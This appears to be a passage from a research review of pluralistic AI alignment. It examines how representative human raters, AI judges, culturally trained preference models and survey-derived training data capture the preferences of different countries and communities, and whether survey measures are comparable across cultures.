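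Under extension, a representative sample would be a mistake. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and screened labelers partly by how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. A random sample of citizens is also a poor way to check a fact such as the dose of a medicine. Diversity can still help in judging harm, because people in different situations notice different dangers, but the mix of labelers doesn't have to match the population.

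When developers use raters to measure a community's preferences, the raters must be representative for the result to be accurate. An unrepresentative sample gives the wrong answer about whether Brazilians find a joke offensive, just as a bad poll does. If the raters instead have the authority to decide for others, their legitimacy depends on being representative, because nobody elected them and their only claim to decide is that they are a fair selection of the people affected. Coyne adds that the developer must also agree to be bound by their decision.

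On this account, the participants in OpenAI's study provided evidence of what they preferred, and the company made the decision itself. The requirement to read English matters because it distorts the estimate of what people in the 19 countries want, but even a perfect sample would not have given the participants a say in the outcome.

The participants in Anthropic's experiment came closer to having authority, since every statement that survived moderation and passed the cutoff went into the constitution. Coyne classes the method as a mix of authority and evidence, in which the AI labeler extends the public body's judgment instead of the designer's. That holds only if the labeler applies the principles as the participants would. People who voted for respect may disagree with a language model's choice of the more respectful answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their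 model followed its constitution, but they could have tested the labeler by asking participants to judge a sample of the answer pairs under the same principles.

No single role for raters suits everything a preference model scores. Coyne would leave tone largely to the developer, which has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, and would measure offensiveness by community standards. He would have a representative body decide whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. He therefore recommends a separate procedure for each quality, though someone still has to decide how much each should count in the final score. A label such as "harmless" covers several of these questions, so a developer that collects one set of comparisons for all of them will use the wrong raters for some.

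Representation also requires choosing a population. Törnberg and colleagues note that their own remedy, mixing feedback from both parties, keeps models from drifting apart but leaves open whose preferences should define the common target. They pooled feedback from Americans, and a representative sample of Americans has a plausible claim to set rules for a chatbot used in the United States, but a much weaker one when it answers people in Kenya or Japan.

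## AI judges and preference models applied to other communities

Developers usually train one preference model and apply it everywhere, rather than collect new comparisons for each community that uses their chatbot. They thereby assume that answers favored by the original raters or AI labeler will also suit people elsewhere. The model can fail in a new community because it ranks answers in the wrong order, because it ranks them correctly but scores them all too high or too low, or because it lacks information about a local custom that determines which answer is right. These failures need different remedies, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one has occurred.

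### GPT-4's agreement with different annotators

An AI labeler may agree with some people more than others before any preference model learns from it. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 labeled the dataset used to train the Ultra preference model. GPT-4 read four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for every score. It agreed with student annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other. Like the agreement rates that Lee and colleagues reported, this is weak evidence of how often an AI labeler would agree with people unlike the annotators.

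Cui and colleagues also trained a version of Ultra on GPT-4's scores alone, and it predicted human choices in four older datasets 65 to 68% of the time. Adding human comparisons from three of those datasets raised accuracy on the same three by four to seven points. Accuracy on the fourth, which supplied no training data, rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The datasets differ in both their tasks and their raters, so either difference, or both, could explain why the gains didn't carry over.

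*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of annotators at the Chinese company Baichuan, one made up of highly educated staff with special training and the other of people hired from the general public. On 209 pairs of answers, the two groups gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) 70% of the time. GPT-4 labeled 85 pairs, which the company's staff had picked mainly because the two groups disagreed. It agreed with the trained group on 64% of them and with the general-public group on 44%.

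The gap suggests that GPT-4 judges more like trained specialists than like the public, but the evidence is weak. With 85 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points. Using only pairs on which the two groups disagreed also exaggerates the gap, because GPT-4 would match both groups equally often on pairs where they made the same choice. The larger test included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. If the 85 pairs were similar, the gap may only reflect that the trained annotators were right more often.

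### Stories rated by members of five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with people from the communities that the texts described. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score text, so it does the same kind of work as an AI labeler.

Seven language models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in five communities in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mozambique. Nineteen people each scored about 40 stories set in their own community, from 0 (nothing culturally relevant) to 100 (a strong, authentic fit). Some mistakes were obvious to them, such as when sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe, or when one story described a traditional Xhosa dance as something to eat.

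Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the same stories on the same scale without seeing the communities' ratings. In the table, agreement between raters is about 0 at chance level and 1 when scores are identical. The correlations compare each judge's scores with the community's average scores, and they would not change if a judge scored every story 40 points higher.

| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Raters' average score | Correlation with the five judges | Judges' average error |
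|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

On the Luo stories, the AI judges tracked the Luo raters' average at least as well as a member of that group would. Given how much the six Luo raters disagreed, one of them would be expected to correlate at about 0.75 with the average of the other five. Every AI judge had a higher correlation than that with the Luo average.

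On the AmaXhosa stories, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Disagreement between the two raters doesn't explain this, because a judge that matched their shared view perfectly would be expected to correlate at about 0.88 with their average, and the best judge reached only 0.40. But with only 40 stories, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 0.6, and the two raters, both women in their late twenties, can't represent all AmaXhosa.

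### Wrong order and shifted scale

GPT-5.5's results for two of the communities show why how a judge ranks stories and how high it scores them need separate checks. On the AmaXhosa stories, its average error was zero, but its scores correlated with the raters' at only 0.28. On the Xichangana stories, the correlation was higher, at 0.51, but the model scored the stories 36 points too high on average.

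The average squared difference between two sets of scores splits into three parts. If j stands for the judge's scores and h for the human averages, with means j̄ and h̄, standard deviations s and correlation r, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i(j_i-h_i)^2=(\bar j-\bar h)^2+(s_j-s_h)^2+2s_js_h(1-r)$$

The first part comes from scoring everything too high or too low, the second from spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly, and the third from failing to rise and fall with the human scores.

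The Xichangana averages had a standard deviation of only 4.5. If GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of 15, the three parts would be 1,296, 110 and 66, so the shift would account for almost nine-tenths of the error. If both standard deviations were 15 for the AmaXhosa stories, the first two parts would be zero and the third would be 324. GPT-5.5 would then typically be off by 18 points on a single story, even though its average error would be zero.

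A shift can be corrected with a few local ratings. The developer asks local people to rate some stories, works out the average gap and subtracts it from the judge's scores. If the gap varied by about 13 points from story to story, 20 rated stories would be enough to estimate the average to within roughly six points. Each community needs its own correction. Lowering all of GPT-5.5's scores, for example, would make its Kikuyu results worse, because it already underrated those stories by 15 points. Kimi-K2.6 underrated them by 16.

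Correcting a judge's average rating of the AmaXhosa stories does not change how it ranks them. To correct the ranking, a developer would need many more ratings or comparisons from the community, either to train on or to find a judge that ranks the stories as community members do.

Whether a shift in scores matters depends on how the scores are used. An AI labeler's scores are often used only to compare answers to the same prompt, and adding 36 points to both answers doesn't change which one scores higher. The same shift would do harm if a health service published every story that scored above 60, because the judges gave the Xichangana stories scores in the sixties while local raters gave them about 25.

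Part of that gap may exist because the Xichangana raters used the scale more strictly. Raters also marked passages and image details as fitting their community or not. The Xichangana raters judged 31% of what they marked to be a poor fit, and the AmaXhosa raters 32%, yet the two groups' average scores were 38 points apart. But some Xichangana raters also complained that stories contained nothing local at all, which leaves little to mark. No one rated another community's stories, so it is hard to tell whether the raters were stricter or the stories were worse.

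Language is another possible cause. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest were in English. One participant pointed out that the Portuguese stories overused the gerund in a way typical of Brazilians. A judge that checked only whether the Portuguese was fluent would miss this.

### When a judge doesn't know the local custom

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice cultural and linguistic errors, and it provides more evidence of gaps in knowledge like the one about the Brazilian gerund. For the test, 44 native speakers marked what seemed wrong in 1,050 answers to everyday requests, written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. A story set in Bangladesh, for example, put its character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another answer used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant,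 although many Indonesians associate that scent with funerals.

No AI judge found more than 48% of the errors that human annotators had spotted. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, but only 46% of the passages it flagged contained an error that annotators had confirmed. Giving judges a list of error types with examples helped them detect the subtler errors.

Giving an AI judge a description of the relevant custom helps to distinguish missing information from a difference in values. If the judge then ranks answers correctly, it was missing information, but if it still ranks them wrongly, it is giving too much weight to something else.

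In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges read a documented norm and decided whether an answer followed it. They matched human annotators on about 86% of 105 labels. The annotators had read the same norm, so the test shows that judges can apply a stated norm, but not that the norm describes the community correctly. The judges were stricter than the annotators, accepting about 49% of the answers compared with 59%.

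A model can also try to recall the relevant custom itself. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trains generative preference models to write down local criteria before they judge. This improved results by more than 10% on average over the starting model. The method can only work where the model has some relevant knowledge.

### Small preference models trained on local customs

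In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on the customs of 19 cultures. They collected 1,629 norms from existing datasets and had language models write scenes in which a norm mattered but wasn't mentioned. Other language models wrote answers, and an AI labeler that was shown the norm scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons and used them to train two small preference models. These models saw only the culture, the scene and the answers, so they had to learn which custom applied in order to predict the labels.

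Each preference model then picked the best of 16 answers to new questions. NormCompass is the researchers' own test and is scored from 1 to 5. CultureForest comes from other work and has its own scoring.

| Who picked the answer | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, larger | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
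| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM (Gemma 2) | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

CRISP's 0.6-billion-parameter model beat a general model more than 100 times its size. The larger CRISP model and the first Skywork model in the table have the same number of parameters and come from the same base model family, so the difference between them is probably due more to the training data than to the base model.

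All seven general preference models in the study did worse than random choice on CultureForest, and each did worse when picking from 16 answers than from 8. The answers they ranked highest were therefore slightly less appropriate than average. A German example suggests a reason. The custom at a workplace farewell party in Germany is to open a gift in front of colleagues, but the general models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. They seem to have rewarded politeness without accounting for which action counts as polite in Germany.

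CRISP's lead on NormCompass is less convincing than its lead on CultureForest because GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the training data and graded the NormCompass answers. CRISP may therefore have partly learned that grader's preferences. However, the grader agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Training a chatbot on the scores produced a larger contrast. Reinforcement learning with CRISP raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's CultureForest score from 56.2 to 57.6, while training with the Skywork model lowered it to 24.0. A drop that large may have causes besides culture, since Yuan and colleagues traced a much smaller drop in another run to answers in an invalid format.

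Both tests covered only cultures in CRISP's training data, so the results show that training on a community's customs works but not how CRISP would perform on a culture outside that data. The customs also came from reference collections rather than a survey. CRISP may therefore encode the rule that Germans should open gifts at once without encoding any estimate of how many Germans care about it.

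### Following a user's stated values

Customs can often be looked up, but people who know the same customs can hold different values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the right answer for a user after being told that user's values. Each of the 288 invented users combined one of 18 sets of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as for warm or concise answers.

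GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to 24 questions that people had asked in PRISM. In some pairs the replies took different sides, for example on the importance of family, and in others they differed only in style. Four AI judges and two Skywork preference models then chose a reply for each user.

When given no information about the user, all six models favored secular answers, such as those that give less importance to God and national pride. With these defaults, the models would rank many answers in the wrong order for a religious public.

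A full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values raised the best model's accuracy from 42% to about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%, which suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. But the researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant statements, so the high figure is largely a result of that selection and doesn't show that the Skywork models would come close to 99% with a shorter profile.

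Letting the judge reason first raised accuracy by five to six points for GPT-4.1-Mini when the profile described values, and by two to four points for Qwen. It didn't help the other two judges.

When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six models tended to favor style, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. The profile included the relevant values, so a lack of information can't explain this preference. The two preference models were better at matching style than values, while the larger AI judges gained most from being told the user's values.

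It is less clear whether this was a mistake, because the profile didn't specify whether warmth or devoutness mattered more, and no real user chose between the replies. A religious person might well prefer a warm, secular answer to a cold, devout one. A conjoint experiment with real people could measure that trade-off and show how far to retrain the models.

### Models trained for one country

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of five countries (the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy). Each started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the preferences of people in its country. During training, another language model drew on theories of personality, culture and morality to suggest why someone of the participant's age, education and political leaning might have made the recorded choice. The finished model writes such reasons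 itself before it predicts a choice, which makes it closer to an AI judge than to a preference model that outputs a score.

The country models scored 66.9% on a test of personal preferences, compared with 64.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model. On PRISM, the Brazilian model predicted 68.7% of Brazilians' choices, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For India, the figures were 64.2% and 59.3%.

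Dey and colleagues had trained the models on a different dataset, so the models' skill carried over to new questions and new people. The comparisons with Gemini don't establish that the country mattered, because training to predict anyone's choices could also help a model outperform Gemini. To show that it mattered, the comparisons would need to test whether each model does better on its own country than the other models do, as in the experiment with raters from four countries.

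### Groups left out of training

Holding a group out of training is a more direct test of whether a model transfers to that group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, using a model that predicts whether a particular person would find a social media post offensive. Like a preference model, it has to predict the judgments of people it wasn't trained on. The researchers removed raters from Oceania, Brazilians, people over 50, people who gave their gender as "other" and one socioeconomic group from the training data, then tested the model on both familiar and held-out raters.

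| Measure | Familiar groups | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one person | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Squared error for a post's average rating | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Rank correlation with average ratings | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Guessing would score 50% on balanced accuracy, so the model was little better than guessing even before it was applied to new groups. Its predictions of how offensive a whole set of raters would find a post were more useful, but they got worse on the new groups. The lower correlation means that the model also ranked the posts less well, so correcting for a shift in the rating scale wouldn't be enough.

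Some of the extra error may be noise. As Wang and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper, the expected error for an average of n people's ratings is

$$\text{expected error}=\text{model error}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the part of the variation between individuals that the model can't predict. Suppose σ² is 0.2 and a post has 25 familiar raters but only 5 from held-out groups. Noise would then contribute 0.008 to one error and 0.040 to the other, which would explain more than half of the increase from 0.070 to 0.122. Testing both on the same number of raters per post would remove this difference.

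Models of the same design transferred better to other datasets. When trained on one of three collections of offensiveness ratings, they had an average squared error of 0.088 on the other two, compared with 0.075 on the one they were trained on. But the groups in these collections differ little, so a model can transfer well between them without learning anything about them. No single trait, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same post, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

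Telling a model who the rater is can still improve its predictions of average ratings. Across nine language models that received only instructions, adding the rater's profile and asking the model to reason about it cut the squared error for average ratings from 0.191 to 0.128, while accuracy for individuals stayed at about 59%. Using profiles also carries risks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions and identifies that training as a source of bias when a judge answers on a group's behalf. One of Wang and colleagues' models reasoned from the stereotype that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offense. A developer who relies on profiles should therefore check the predictions against ratings from members of each group.

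## Feedback generated from national surveys for a chosen country

National surveys record how many people in a country hold a view, which the collections of customs behind CRISP do not. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn survey answers from known populations into comparisons for training. Because the populations were known, the researchers could check how much of their opinion the trained model had picked up.

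They used the comparisons to tune chatbots directly by DPO and trained no separate preference model, so the results are evidence about policies.

### From a survey answer to a training example

The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the long-running World Values Survey and European Values Study. In the 2017 to 2022 round, the European Values Study covered Europe, the World Values Survey covered the rest of the world, and the two shared a core questionnaire. Trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people face to face in 92 countries and territories. The national samples are designed to be representative and typically include at least 1,200 people.

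Interviewers asked the questions in 59 groups, and the researchers kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. The psychologist Milton Rokeach called such views prescriptive beliefs. The researchers dropped groups about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. The choice was partly a matter of judgment, and two coders agreed on 79.7% of the groups. The researchers kept all 35 that either coder had marked as prescriptive, then added six more on review.

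They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Simulations showed that 100 people were enough to match that mix closely, but a percentage based on 100 people's opinions has a margin of error of about ten points. The dataset is based on the answers of 2,000 people, regardless of how many comparisons it contains.

A language model wrote the comparisons in two stages. For each person and question group, it was given the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers, and it wrote five dilemmas that the person might bring to a chatbot, each with one reply the person should prefer and one they should reject. It was then prompted to expand both replies into persuasive advice of the usual length. The researchers switched at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to dilute the tendencies of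 any one model. They report about 500,000 comparisons in total, although five dilemmas for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would give 410,000.

One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In a dilemma written for her, coworkers at a factory plan an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises her not to join because she could lose her job, and suggests reporting the hazards to a government agency. The rejected reply argues that companies often act quickly when workers disrupt operations. The paper doesn't include her survey answer, but the World Values Survey asks whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never join one, and the preferred reply fits the last option.

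If so, her answer determined only which reply won. Someone who would never join an unofficial strike may fear dismissal, distrust the organizers or think such strikes are wrong. The language model supplied the first of these reasons for her. A chatbot trained on the example learns that reason along with the conclusion. It also learns to base its advice on what she would do herself, though she might be happy for others to strike.

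The researchers read 50 examples and judged that 98% followed the direction of the survey answers. They also found a few cultural mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal.

### Tests of the data and the tuned models

To check whether national differences survived the rewriting, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a respondent's country, using data from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time with a numerical summary of the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing.

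The summary subtracts each rejected reply from the preferred one, which removes details that appear in both, such as a city's name. But the language model had access to each respondent's country when it generated the replies, so part of the 78.0% could come from its assumptions about what Indians or Brazilians prefer. Pairing Indian demographic details with a Japanese respondent's answers would test this. If the classifier still predicted India, the language model's assumptions would be affecting the replies more than the survey answers do.

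The researchers next tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries and compared it with GLOBE, an older survey of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE describes a society on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards performance or accepts differences in power. Each chatbot answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7. If μ̂ is chatbot m's average rating on dimension d and μ is country c's GLOBE score, the error is

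$$\mathrm{MAE}(m,c)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat\mu_{m,d}-\mu_{c,d}\right|$$

Tuning reduced the error for all five countries, with reductions ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. The survey answers contributed to this improvement. With 5,000 comparisons based on the survey, the error for India fell by 18.1%, but it fell by 7.0% when the researchers generated the same number from invented Indian personas.

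Telling the untuned chatbot that "the user is from India", or from another of the countries, reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3%, but other prompts may work better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer chatbots on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Stating the user's country brought GPT-5.4's answers about 2% closer to those of people there, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer brought them 21% closer. Three of the four chatbots did best when asked for a prediction. A model can evidently have more information about a country's opinions than it uses when told only where the user lives, so PLURAL's advantage over prompting might shrink against a better prompt.

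Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also read pairs of replies, one from the tuned model and one from the untuned model, and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. They chose the tuned model's reply 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance.

These percentages come from the 36 dilemmas on which GPT-5 Mini's ratings of the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests. The evaluators in India and Brazil were mostly men under 30. Asking them about their country rather than themselves reduces the effect of that imbalance, but their impression of what is typical there may be a stereotype.

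### Less variation between countries

On GLOBE, the five countries' profiles differ from each other by 0.494 points on average. The five tuned chatbots had moved towards their targets, but they differed from each other by only 0.089 points, about 18% as much.

The untuned chatbot's error for India was 1.304, far more than the typical distance between two countries, and tuning on Indian data cut it to 0.943. Suppose the chatbot tuned for Brazil differs from the one tuned for India by the average amount, 0.089. Its error for India would then be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, or 21% below the untuned chatbot's, so training on Brazilian answers would also have produced at least three-quarters of the improvement for India.

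Much of the gain may therefore reflect something the five datasets share, such as replies that take sides, rather than the values of one population. Scoring each tuned chatbot against all five countries would show whether this is the case, as would asking Indian evaluators to choose between the chatbots tuned for India and for Brazil.

The training method accounts for some of the lost variation. When the researchers trained the chatbots only to imitate the preferred replies, the chatbots kept 23% of the variation between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The data evidently contained more national variation than the chatbots learned through DPO.

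Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss when they tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They had each model simulate people from every country and measured how much the answers differed between countries, on a scale where 0 means identical answers. Real respondents scored 37.9, the untuned models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every tuned model below 11, even though tuning made the answers match those of real individuals more often.

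A model can match more individuals by giving everyone the most popular answer. If 60% of a country's people say yes to a question, a model that always says yes matches 60% of them. A model that says yes 60% of the time, at random, matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, although it reproduces the country's opinion distribution exactly. So a model can score higher on individual accuracy by leaving out minority views. The human figure of 37.9 also includes disagreement between individuals, so not all of the lost variation was between countries.

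Correcting a model for one group can also make it worse for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five demographic groups whose answers it reproduced worst. Its error fell for all five, but the groups with the highest error changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

### Gender equality and harmful opinions

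PLURAL's chatbots improved on most of GLOBE's dimensions but hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason. Matching some countries more closely would require a chatbot to say, for example, that men have a stronger right to a job than women, and developers train chatbots not to say such things. This explanation is plausible but untested. The chatbots also got worse on the dimension that measures kindness and concern for others, which a conflict with safety training doesn't obviously explain.

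The dataset doesn't filter such views. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, the language model wrote replies defending it. The researchers leave others to decide how to handle these examples, and ask whether a chatbot that repeats them would be representing a culture or reproducing a harmful bias.

Whether a chatbot should reflect a country's average views depends on what it is for. A research tool that estimates how Malaysians would vote on a policy is wrong if it makes them look more egalitarian than they are. But when a Malaysian woman asks a chatbot whether to apply for a job, the majority's opinion of her rights is a poor reason to advise her against it, and she may be among the many Malaysians who disagree with the majority. *PLURAL* targets national averages, so it can reproduce a majority's view while misrepresenting most of the people whom that view would harm.

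*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* goes further and rejects matching populations as the main goal. It argues that human values also produce failing societies, and that developers should train AI to meet fixed minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Those standards would rule out some of PLURAL's examples, such as the defenses of bribery in countries where it is illegal, but would help less with unequal treatment that a country's law permits.

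Survey respondents also never agreed to set a chatbot's behavior. PLURAL bases its feedback on their answers but gives them no say in what that feedback rewards.

### Comparisons made by people in five countries

An alternative is to ask people directly which replies they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators came from a data-labeling platform, so they are not national samples like those used for PLURAL, though a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

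The team separately surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the replies to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. The range of these replies covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

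This matters for any preference dataset, because raters can only choose between the replies they see. If a grieving person wants a reply that draws on their faith but all four candidates are secular, their choice will only show which secular reply was better written. In 60 to 80% of cases, four replies sampled from a model in the usual way included none that favored tradition, or none that put security first. The researchers got much more variety from a single model by asking it to write four replies that "represent diverse values".

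They tested the effect on training with prompts from PRISM and a GPT-4o labeler that always favored one chosen value. Even with this perfectly consistent labeling, models tuned on replies sampled in the usual way expressed that value hardly more than before, because the replies were too alike. Models tuned on the varied replies beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

Each pair of replies in PLURAL disagrees about values, but a language model decided which reply the respondent would prefer. People made the choices in Community Alignment, though often on requests where values hardly mattered. For India, PLURAL reduced the error on GLOBE more than Community Alignment did, with 18,096 training comparisons to Community Alignment's 53,988. Indian evaluators preferred the chatbot trained on PLURAL 62% of the time, while evaluators in Brazil were split almost evenly, at 52%.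 GLOBE may have favored PLURAL, since its dilemmas require a decision and PLURAL's replies were written to take sides.

### Regional models with American opinions

Training a model on a country's own language may not be enough to give it that country's values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones. It first placed the models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of national values, which is based on ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. When given an ordinary prompt, every Indian model was farther from India on this map than the United States was.

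They also used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the six Indian models were significantly closer to American opinion, and the other three were not clearly closer to either country's. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

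Part of the American lean may come from how confident the models are. The researchers used the same similarity measure as Durmus and colleagues. On the military question, a model completely certain of the Americans' favorite answer would score 0.54 with Americans, but one completely certain of the Indians' favorite would score only 0.30 with Indians, because Indians are more divided. Confident models will therefore tend to score higher with Americans on questions where Americans agree more than Indians do. This doesn't explain Sarvam-M's answer, which was the favorite in the United States but not in India.

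Most of the Indian models started from general ones, and the extra training didn't reliably add local knowledge. The researchers could compare four of the Indian models with their base models on 46 questions about Indian customs, and three did worse than their base models. One of the three fell from 57% to 45%. A model can thus keep its base model's values while losing some of its knowledge of India.

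A model developed in a country doesn't necessarily match that country's population either. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared Bielik with an American Gemma model and a Chinese Qwen model, and none of the three matched its home country best. Qwen's largest error was on Chinese respondents. It was also by far the smallest of the three, which may explain some of its errors, but not why it matched Chinese respondents worst.

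### Whether survey answers are comparable across countries

All these studies assume that the same survey answer means roughly the same thing in Brazil as in Japan. Political scientists call the statistical version of this assumption measurement invariance. A common model treats the answer x of person i in country g as

$$x_{ig}=\tau_g+\lambda_g\,\eta_{ig}+\varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here η is the value the question is meant to measure, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the answer expected when η is zero, and ε is noise. The weakest form of invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same value everywhere. A stronger form also requires equal λ, and comparing national averages also requires equal τ. Suppose two countries both have an average η of 5 and a λ of 1, but τ is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their average answers will be 5 and 6, and a researcher will see a cultural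 difference that isn't there.

In 2016, Alemán and Woods tested the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map and two later measures, and concluded that most were comparable only among a few rich Western countries. Their test covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with only one country in each of three zones. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a newer index of 12 questions across all ten zones and found that this index also failed. Only the three questions about whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable passed, under a less strict version of the test.

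In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart replied that their measures describe societies rather than individuals, and that researchers should judge the measures by how well they predict other things, such as democracy. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues added in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that a failed test may result from arithmetic. Suppose 5% of a country's people accept abortion and 30% accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.35. In a country where the figures are 45% and 50%, it can reach 0.90. The questions may therefore look less closely related in the first country even though people in both countries understand them the same way.

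Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied to an earlier online version of that article in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that statistical methods for ordered answers already deal with this problem. They also object that using a measure to predict democracy across countries assumes that its scores are comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stood by their argument in *Against the Mainstream*. The arithmetic shows that a failed test isn't proof of misunderstanding, but it gives no positive reason to think that people in different countries understood the questions alike.

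The dispute most directly affects the map in *Fluent but Foreign*, because Alemán and Woods tested the two dimensions the map uses. The claim that an American is closer than an Indian model to Indian values depends on distances between national averages on those dimensions. The result for individual questions, such as the one on military rule, doesn't depend on combining answers into an index, though people may still have understood the same question differently.

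PLURAL also avoids the indices, because it gives the language model each person's answers directly. The language model then has to interpret those answers in English. If Japanese and Brazilian parents mean different things by an "independent" child, the survey still records the same answer for both. The language model writes dilemmas around whichever meaning it assumes, so the training data contains a definite opinion where the survey answer was ambiguous.

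The GLOBE evaluation also depends on the national scores and the chatbots' scores being comparable. The national scores come from managers filling in questionnaires, while the chatbots' scores come from GPT-5 Mini rating their advice. If GPT-5 Mini rates everything about a point higher than managers would, the untuned chatbot will look far from every country, and any training that lowers the ratings it receives will look like progress towards all of them. This could be one reason the chatbots improved so much while remaining so similar.

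Researchers could check PLURAL's comparisons by asking new samples of people in several countries the original survey questions, then showing the same people the generated replies in their own language. If 85% of Indians but only 60% of Brazilians who gave the same survey answer chose the reply written for it, the comparisons would represent Indian opinion better than Brazilian opinion.
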